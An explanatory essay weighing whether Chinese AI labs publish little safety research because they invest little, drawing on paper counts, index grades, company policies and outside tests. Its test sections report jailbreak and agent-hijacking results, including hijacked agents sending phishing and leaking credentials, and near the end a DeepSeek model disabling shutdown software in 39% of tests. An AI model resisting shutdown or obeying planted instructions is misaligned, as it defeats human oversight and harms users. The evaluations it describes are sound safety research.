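# Do Chinese AI labs publish little safety research because they invest little in safety?

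## The disagreement and what would settle it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a great deal about the safety of their AI models, through research papers, test results, model documentation and company safety policies. China's leading developers publish far less. Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg column on Chinese companies, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to September 2026, of which 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. Some observers infer that Chinese companies spend little on safety, while others think that the work exists but outsiders do not see it.

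Five companies matter most here. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. By July 2026 it was partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, field notes by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) from that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Alibaba, also in Hangzhou, is an e-commerce and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, develops the GLM models in Beijing, and Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, develops the Kimi models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, focuses on models that handle images, video and sound as well as text.

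### What "investing in safety" means

Safety investment is the staff, computing power, money and time before release that a company devotes to making its models safe. It can mean the total or the share of the company's resources, and a company can invest more than another by one measure and less by the other. For example, a company with 20 of its 200 technical staff working on safety would have a larger share on safety than a company with 250 of its 5,000 (10% against 5%), but far fewer people.

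To judge whether a lab neglects safety, we need to know the share of its resources that it spends on safety, because that reflects its priorities. The number of papers depends mostly on the total, because 20 people write fewer papers than 250. The total also matters more than the share for how dangerous a model is, because testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that US limits on chip exports leave Chinese labs with less computing power for safety tests. If so, the total would fall even at a company whose priorities had not changed. The same people want Washington to ease its restrictions, so their claim calls for some caution.

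The answer also depends on which kind of safety is meant. Content safety means preventing outputs that are illegal, offensive or politically forbidden. Frontier safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable models, for example through help with weapons or cyberattacks, or through loss of human control over the model. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Triolo notes that in China it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to catastrophic risks. A company could therefore have hundreds of people working on *anquan* and almost nobody working on frontier safety.

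### Three explanations of the silence

The simplest explanation is that the companies put their people and chips into making models more capable and do no more on safety than the rules require. Graylin reported roughly this after a trip to Shanghai, saying that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own.

Foreign observers may also miss public safety work because it appears in Chinese, on company websites or under the names of university co-authors. Chinese research on frontier safety has grown. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that studies and tests AI models, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months before May 2024. But that figure covers the whole country, so it could rise steeply even if the five companies published nothing. Language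 is also a weak explanation for why observers would miss the companies' research papers. As the host of The Cognitive Revolution pointed out in *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode from autumn 2025, Chinese companies publish many kinds of technical methods at international conferences, generally in English.

The remaining explanation is that Chinese labs do safety work without publishing it. Chinese regulators require a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI product to the public, so a developer may test its models carefully, send the results to the authorities and see no reason to publish them. It may also run further tests and share the results with no one.

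These accounts lead to different expectations about the evidence.

| Evidence | If neglect is the reason | If poor visibility is the reason | If private reporting is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper counts | Low in English and Chinese, even at companies that publish freely on capabilities | Low in English-language counts, much higher once Chinese sources and joint papers are in | Low in every language |
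| Tests of released models | Weak, above all on risks that regulators do not check | Close to US models of similar capability | Good on whatever regulators check; on other risks, only as good as the unpublished work |
| Staffing | Few safety specialists, with little say over release | Sizeable teams, visible in Chinese job advertisements and author lists | Sizeable teams, many of them in compliance and security departments |
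| Internal documents | Thin, recent or written after release | Largely public already, in Chinese | Detailed, and older than the company's first safety publication |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A company might do a lot of content safety work and report it privately while neglecting frontier safety. A single judgment about "safety" as a whole would then be wrong about one of the two.

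Counting papers can show whether published safety research is being overlooked, but not whether a lab neglects safety or reports its work privately, since either would leave few papers in any language. Tests of released models are better for distinguishing the two, because anyone with access to a model can run them even if the developer has published nothing. However, a model may do badly because its developer did not care about safety, because the developer lacked money, or because the testers ran the open weights without the filters that protect the company's online service. Budgets, staff lists and dated internal test reports would come closest to settling the matter, but companies rarely disclose them.

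### How much silence proves

A company's silence about safety is evidence of neglect only to the extent that a company investing heavily in safety would be less likely to stay silent. Suppose, for illustration, that neglectful companies stay silent 95% of the time, and that we start out thinking neglect and heavy investment are equally likely. If heavy investors stay silent only 20% of the time, silence raises the probability of neglect from 50% to about 83%, but if they stay silent 80% of the time, it rises only to about 54%.

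A lot depends on how much a Chinese company that did invest heavily in safety would have published. It would have had less to gain from publishing than a US company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies on their safety practices, links the newer safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. These frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them, so part of the US companies' openness is compliance with rules that require public documents. But it would be a little odd for a developer that already publishes its training methods to do serious frontier safety research and publish none of it. The lack of publications is therefore some evidence of low investment,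 though stronger for frontier safety than for content safety, where a company has an obvious reason not to publish its lists of forbidden topics.

The institute acknowledges the same difficulty in its own grades. It writes that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". Publishing can also make a company look safer than it is. One of the institute's reviewers complained of "safety-washing" by companies that present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

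### Who leans which way

Concordia AI is the most prominent group disputing the charge of neglect. In an August 2025 TIME article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, cited a Politburo study session at which Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and a doubling of Chinese papers on frontier safety within a year. These facts concern the Chinese state and Chinese science, and don't show how much DeepSeek or Moonshot spends on safety.

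Concordia is also involved in the work it describes. It advises Chinese labs and government bodies, and it wrote a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution that builds its own models. DeepSeek's risk management policy of December 2026 refers to red lines from that framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A week before that policy, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned and paid for. Concordia states that it fixed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, some of which are unflattering to DeepSeek.

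The reviewers for the FLI Index are harder on the Chinese companies but do not treat them as a special case. The July 2026 edition gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The reviewers complained that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. They called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. That concern would tend to lower every company's grades and does not obviously favour either country. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not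 answer the institute's survey, so their grades depend even more on what they publish.

US officials have mostly talked about winning. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* collects examples from 2025, including Donald Trump's executive order on "America's global AI dominance" and a call from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, "to win the AI race". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government body closest to the evidence, and its mandate includes assessing the AI systems of US adversaries. It has technical staff and runs tests, but it works for a government that is competing with the companies it tests.

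Think tanks are divided. Daniel Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report, argues that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" and serves political control. Remler previously led AI policy in an office of the US State Department. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) took a middle position on the new China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It called the association a significant victory for Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, but left open how much influence it would have within China. A year later, Triolo thought that China's safety institutions had matured into a serious network. His view is compatible with Graylin's low opinion of the labs, because most of the institutions Triolo describes are not AI companies.

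Leaders of US labs have a commercial interest in the answer, since they compete with Chinese developers for customers and lobby the government that sets the rules for both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has criticised DeepSeek, citing Anthropic's own safety tests. Technical staff from leading developers have also reasoned explicitly from premises such as "China doesn't care about AI safety", according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who heard them at a conference in Berkeley in 2025.

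### The race argument

People mostly use that premise to argue that the United States should not slow down AI development. They reason that because Chinese labs neglect safety, the world is safer if US labs lead than if Chinese labs do. Tse summarizes the argument as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" and calls its logic flawed.

Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that a US lead is safe, or even much safer. That depends on how careful the US labs are, and the FLI Index reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" for extreme risks even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If nobody knows how to control a very advanced system, it helps little that a careful company builds it first. A US lead would not remove the risk from Chinese models either. Remler, who does not advocate slowing down, insists that a Chinese system that can run a cyberattack on its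 own is a threat whether or not an American system is better. If its weights are open, anyone can download it.

The claim that a US lead is safer supports "do not slow down" only if any delay would lose that lead. A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for testing and still be ahead. Delay in the United States might also slow the followers somewhat, since Remler reports that Chinese developers train on the outputs of stronger US models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in June 2026 that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. Carnegie adds that the rules did not cause this, and since they began as protection for the censorship system, they are weak evidence of how much thorough frontier testing would burden developers. But China's progress under them makes it hard to maintain that imposing any requirement on developers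 before release means losing the race.

Only a narrower claim survives, which is that US developers should not stop alone, for an indefinite time, while a careless rival carries on. That position is reasonable, and it leaves room for testing requirements and for a pause that both countries agree to. Many people who want a US lead do not need the premise. Remler's case rests mainly on the nature of the Chinese party-state, so it would stand even if DeepSeek hired many more safety researchers.

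Critics of the race argument also point out that several US labs had pledged to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. According to the FLI Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided those pledges. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. This makes the race argument partly circular. A US lead is supposed to be safer because US labs take precautions, but they may relax those precautions because a rival does not take them.

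The labs' defence is that if the most careful developer stops and the others do not, less careful companies will take the lead, and the pause may have made things worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. Under those conditions, what Chinese labs actually do about safety, and whether anyone can check it, matters a great deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made a related case for talks between the two governments in July 2026, arguing that some of the pressure to race may ease if each side knows more about which safety practices the other uses.

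In November 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards, as Xiaojie Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Neither company had an agreement with a Chinese developer at the time, which complicates the view that US labs slow down only if others do too.

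## What the companies publish and what they say about their own safety work

Research papers are the easiest safety publications to compare across companies. For the July 2026 FLI Index, the Future of Life Institute counted the technical safety papers of nine companies up to 31 May 2026. The table shows each company's count and its overall grade from the expert panel.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 | Total | Overall grade |
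|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 | C |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 | C |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D- |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | F |

A paper counts as frontier safety research if it could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This includes research on how models work internally and on testing for dangerous capabilities. The institute excludes papers on capabilities, papers on factual errors ("hallucinations") and model cards, which are developers' descriptions of a model and its test results. A company that tested its models thoroughly but reported the results only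 in model cards would therefore have a count of zero.

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list's papers up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, his project evaluating the safety practices of AI companies. The institute's staff then extended the list and added DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral based on their own research. They may have missed some Chinese papers, especially those with university researchers as lead authors, but they would have had to miss dozens to change the overall finding.

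xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French, have no papers either. Neither company works mainly in Chinese, so language and Chinese disclosure habits cannot be the whole reason for a zero. At xAI, neglect looks like a good explanation, since the institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Z.ai also has a zero, yet it told the institute that it has a safety team of "10+" technical staff.

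The institute treats safety research as a sign of "meaningful investment". A high count is good evidence of that, because nobody can write 46 papers without paying researchers and using a fair amount of computing power. But a company with a count of zero may still be investing in safety, so zeros are weaker evidence. Z.ai, for example, has a safety team but a count of zero.

Funding for outside researchers is more direct evidence. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent research on misalignment, and Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The Future of Life Institute found no grant programme or formal mentorship scheme at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, but it found none at Meta, xAI or Mistral either. The Chinese companies help outside researchers by releasing weights that anyone can study. DeepSeek has also released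 intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve comparable access for a few testing partners. However, the Chinese companies would probably release weights even if no safety researcher wanted them, so the releases are weak evidence that they spend anything on safety.

The panel's grades by subject are more informative than the overall ones. For current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, while DeepSeek and Meta each got a D-. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. We would expect grades like these from companies that work on content safety and do little about frontier safety, but also from companies that keep their frontier testing private. The institute acknowledges this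 limitation of its method.

### Who writes China's safety papers

China as a whole produces a lot of safety research. For its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted papers and preprints on frontier safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found nearly 15 a month in the latest six months, or about 90 in total, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. The FLI Index lists one paper from Alibaba for all of 2024 and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The two lists are not strictly comparable, because Concordia used a broader definition that includes watermarking and the detection of faked images, but the difference is far too large for definitions to explain. Most Chinese safety research therefore happens outside these companies.

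Concordia also identified 11 key research groups, each with at least one senior author on three or more of the papers. Most are in universities, including Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan. The others include Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft's research arm in Beijing, and the Responsible AI team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The US-based Center for AI Safety put a paper by ByteDance's team on its list of the best safety papers of 2023. The paper was on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model. Researchers at WeChat AI, part of Tencent, worked with Peking University on backdoor attacks, which plant hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. The FLI Index covers neither ByteDance nor Tencent, so it gives too bleak a view of Chinese companies in general, but this omission doesn't affect its assessments of DeepSeek and Z.ai.

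This research also counts against the language explanation. Well-known examples from Concordia's report are in English, including Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench (a set of safety test questions) and Fudan's ToolSword (on models that use external tools).

The argument that observers are missing some safety work is stronger when it refers to joint work with universities. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, which has one of the most active safety groups on Concordia's list. A Tsinghua paper could use Z.ai's models, chips or people and still not be credited to the company in a count by developer. It is unclear how often that happens, and it seems unlikely to explain much about DeepSeek, which publishes its main technical papers under its own name.

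Concordia's figures are more than two years old, and company staffing has changed since then. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. A department is more direct evidence of investment than a paper, although its value depends on how many people work there and whether they can delay a release.

### Test results for released models

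The analysis of 857 model releases that Thorbecke cites comes from SemiAnalysis, a California-based technology research firm. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, states that the models came from nine Chinese developers and that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result it could match to the specific model for 31 of them. Only 9 models, or 1.1%, had such a result by the day of launch, so the public could use the other 22 before seeing any safety results. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models, but noted that the companies could have tested them privately.

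The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies released about 95 models each, and most of those cannot have been flagships. Developers often release one model in several sizes and add versions for coding or images, and few would write a separate safety report for each. If only one release in five was a major new model, and all 31 results belonged to major models, the share with a result would be about 18% instead of 3.6%, and the share with a result by launch would be about 5%. Those shares are still low. SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese developers, so its figures do not show how US companies would do on the same measure, and Google and Meta have also released many small models.

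Both counts end before a series of new disclosures in autumn 2026. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a long form of model card, for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. A document of that length probably took a lot of staff time, and at least some of the testing must have been done before it was written. The other steps Thorbecke lists, by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, vary widely in how much investment they would have required.

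### DeepSeek

DeepSeek has changed more than the others. In January 2025 it released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad, with a technical report that contained almost nothing about safety tests. *Nature* published a revised paper on R1 in September 2025, and DeepSeek included a safety report in the supplementary material. The report covers public and in-house benchmarks, several languages, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. DeepSeek judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, roughly level with that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that R1 was safer when the filters on DeepSeek's own service were running.

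An in-house benchmark suggests that someone at DeepSeek was privately working on safety tests, at least for ordinary harmful content. But the results came out eight months after the weights, so they do not show that testing influenced the release.

DeepSeek is also fairly frank about its training data in the supplement. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes DeepSeek's acknowledgement that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models. In a public guide to how its models work, DeepSeek commits to "openness, transparency, and security". This openness makes its lack of safety papers up to May 2026 somewhat stronger evidence that it invested little in safety. There are signs of more recent safety work. In October 2026, Concordia AI discussed how DeepSeek mitigates reward hacking, in which a model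 learns to score well in training without doing the task properly.

The FLI Index also found that DeepSeek had no published safety framework, but that finding is now out of date. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk management policy. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the best models that companies offer only through services they control. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

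| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed models | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines (limits that it says a model must not cross) and adds safeguards, and its new ethics committee approves |
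| L3 | At or above the best closed models | As for L2, and DeepSeek must also record internally that the remaining risk is a sufficient margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. Liu explains that the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company plans to test every model intended for open release without the filters. It also distinguishes between a model's ability to do something harmful, such as deceive people, and its tendency to do it. This distinction is sensible, and a company that thought of safety only as avoiding forbidden topics would be unlikely to draw it.

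A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. A model that needs the committee's approval today could fall into L1 a year later, with the same abilities, if a rival has released the weights of a stronger model by then. Presumably DeepSeek reasons that a release adds little danger when a more capable model is already available to everyone. That is defensible for a single release, but if every open-weight developer reasoned this way, the least careful would in effect set the standard for the rest.

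Outsiders will also have trouble checking how DeepSeek applies the policy. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analysis for the most capable models. DeepSeek will have to state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it released the model, so readers would learn that an L3 model had passed, but perhaps not by how much.

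The policy is mostly a promise, which makes it weak evidence of investment. The ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, legal, model development and operations, so DeepSeek could set it up without hiring any safety researchers. The tests would cost more, because testing each open-weight model in four areas takes staff and computing power, and DeepSeek says that the people who evaluate a model will be organizationally independent of those who manage its release. But the committee is new, and the conditions apply to future releases, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so the policy is little evidence of what DeepSeek was spending when it released R1. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial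 interests.

The assessment of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI is less ambitious than the policy, but it is better evidence of investment in safety because DeepSeek paid for it. One outside assessment is probably a very small expense for a company that trains frontier models, so it shows only a little investment.

### Z.ai

Z.ai is the only Chinese company that answered the institute's survey, and its answers give outsiders their best view of safety staffing at a Chinese developer. Its safety team has "10+" technical staff, who work on immediate product safety. Z.ai also said it has an internal plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but it has not published the plan.

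The staffing figure is direct evidence of investment, and it suggests that the investment is small. If Z.ai had 500 technical staff, for example, ten people would be 2% of them. The figure also suggests that few people, if any, work full time on frontier safety. The plan is unpublished, so it could be anything from a short statement of intentions to a detailed research programme.

Z.ai gave more specific answers about internal deployment, the use of models inside the company. It said it has a formal process for managing the risks, with less strict requirements than for models it offers to the public. The process covers cyber-offence, automated AI research, scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested). Z.ai also said it keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them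 for abnormal activity, and monitors outputs live so that it can edit or replace suspicious ones.

The Future of Life Institute had found no public plan of this kind from Z.ai. If Z.ai's answers are accurate, the company is doing frontier safety work that does not appear in its publications. This is the most concrete support in the companies' own statements for the explanation that Chinese labs do safety work without publishing it. But the answers are self-reported, and Z.ai knew they would affect its grade. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not reply, and may have similar measures or none.

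A different kind of evidence is Thorbecke's report that Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in stages. Delaying a release puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals release new models every few weeks. How much the delay hurt Z.ai depends on how long it lasted and whether the reviews could have stopped the release.

### Alibaba

Alibaba is the only one of the five companies with papers in the FLI count, and four papers in three and a half years is not many for a company of its size. The panel credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. It also noted that Alibaba divides safety work between the Qwen team, which handles the models, and the group's security team. The security team might do a lot of useful work without writing a paper that the institute would count.

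In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team also released Qwen3Guard, a set of guard models that developers can run alongside a chatbot as a filter. They label prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Alibaba had to pay people to build them and use computing power to train them, so they are direct evidence of investment, mainly in content safety. They are also commercially useful to Alibaba, since businesses that build products on Qwen need such filters.

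Commercial motives also make Alibaba's latest decision hard to interpret. According to Thorbecke, the company added new guardrails to its newest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. A closed model is easier to monitor and to withdraw if something goes wrong, but it is also easier to charge for, and Alibaba sells cloud computing.

### Moonshot and MiniMax

The FLI Index does not grade Moonshot or MiniMax, so neither has a paper count or survey answers comparable with those of the other three. The SemiAnalysis review of nine developers includes both.

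Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot was probably giving up something customers wanted, because the skills that help an attacker break into a system also help programmers find and fix weaknesses in their own software. To reduce such skills reliably, a developer also needs people who can measure them. The reduction is therefore better evidence of attention to frontier safety than a general policy statement would be, although it concerns one risk in one model.

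MiniMax is the hardest of the five to assess. Thorbecke lists recent safety steps by other companies but none by MiniMax. It may be doing less than the others, or it may have said less during a few weeks when they were making announcements.

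## Tests of the released models

Unpublished safety work should still make a company's models safer, and outsiders can test whether they are.

The simplest tests ask a model directly for dangerous help, such as how to make a toxin, and count how often it refuses. Jailbreak tests disguise those requests and measure how often the model answers. Hijacking tests apply to models that work as agents, for instance by reading emails or files and acting on what they find. CAISI defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data the agent may read, so that it does something harmful its user never asked for. Plain refusal tests mostly show whether the developer trained the model to refuse requests on a topic at all, while jailbreak and hijacking tests show how well the training withstands attacks.

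### The first tests of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, less than two weeks after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on it. All 50 worked, and the answers included cybercrime instructions and recipes for chemical concoctions (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, gave harmful answers to 26% of them. Chance could not plausibly produce a gap that wide, even with a sample of only 50.

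Other American models did much worse than o1-preview in Cisco's test. GPT-4o answered 86% of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, a much richer company than DeepSeek, answered 96%. R1 came last, but it answered only two more of the 50 prompts than Llama, a difference that could easily be luck.

Cisco sells software that protects companies' AI systems, so it gains when customers worry about unsafe models. Palo Alto Networks and KELA, which also sell security products, reported jailbreaking DeepSeek's models around the same time. Their commercial interest probably affected which model they tested and how much they publicized the results. It gives less reason to doubt the results, because R1's weights are public and anyone can repeat the tests.

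Dario Amodei's criticism is harder to check. On the ChinaTalk podcast in February 2025, he said that DeepSeek had done worse than basically any other model in an Anthropic test of whether models give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said it had no blocks at all against doing so. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, though later ones might be. Amodei gave no scores or sample size and did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing at the time for tighter limits on chip exports to China. His statement is therefore weak evidence by itself, although later government tests of other Chinese models on biology are consistent with it.

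### CAISI's evaluations

In a much larger evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models on requests for help with activities such as phishing and malware.

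Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were also easier to hijack than agents built on leading US models. On average, they were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

The Trump administration used these results politically. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Both are reasons to look closely at how CAISI designed its tests, but CAISI has since published favourable findings about a Chinese model.

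Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most detailed results that any government body has published on a Chinese model's safeguards.

| What CAISI tested | How | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with known attacks | 31 public attacks, planted in emails, calendar events and documents | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with new attacks | An automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |
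| Openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | 30 requests, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them either way |
| Developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) | 10 tasks with no openly malicious purpose, up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without public jailbreaks | Answered more often than US models and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models |

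The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker might have gained little even from a successful one. But someone who wants to develop an exploit does not have to state a criminal purpose, and GLM-5.2 helped with every such task.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so its publications gave no reason to expect GLM-5.2 to resist hijacking better than its Chinese rivals. This supports the view that at least one Chinese company does useful safety work that it doesn't report. It is not proof, since a more capable model may just be better at noticing planted instructions. A model may also learn some refusals without deliberate safety work if its developer trains it on the outputs of US models, as Remler reports that Chinese developers do. Businesses do not want agents that strangers can hijack, so Z.ai would have a commercial reason to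 prevent hijacking even if it cared little about catastrophic risks.

CAISI's other reports on Chinese models contain much less evidence about safety investment. CAISI measured the capabilities and political censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It also measured the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading US models (CAISI, 2026). Neither evaluation tested whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

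The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Weaker hacking ability makes a model less dangerous, but it doesn't require any spending on safety. The institutes also reported that K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, but they had switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities, so the test cannot show whose safeguards were better.

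### Tests by Chinese organisations

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is a useful check on CAISI because it is Chinese and covers 15 developers from several countries. It scores models' dangerous capabilities and safety in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 in a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Their risk scores were also low and stable in all four areas. In cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, the risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. Risk scores rose steeply for Tencent's models in biology and for xAI's Grok in loss of control.

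So an organisation with close ties to Chinese developers also found that the two leading US companies did better than the Chinese ones. But the results did not divide simply by country, since Grok is American.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings are about frontier models in general, so they do not show whether Chinese companies were catching up. A rising index also does not necessarily mean weaker safeguards, because a model that becomes more capable becomes riskier if its safeguards stay the same.

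Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek paid for, compared the August 2026 version with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version was substantially safer than its predecessor, and with guardrails on it did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models. However, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, under jailbreak attacks that adapted to its responses. FAR.AI, a US research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

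Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several. But after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek, although Stan reports that it worked with Tencent, a competitor, on testing the Hy4 model.

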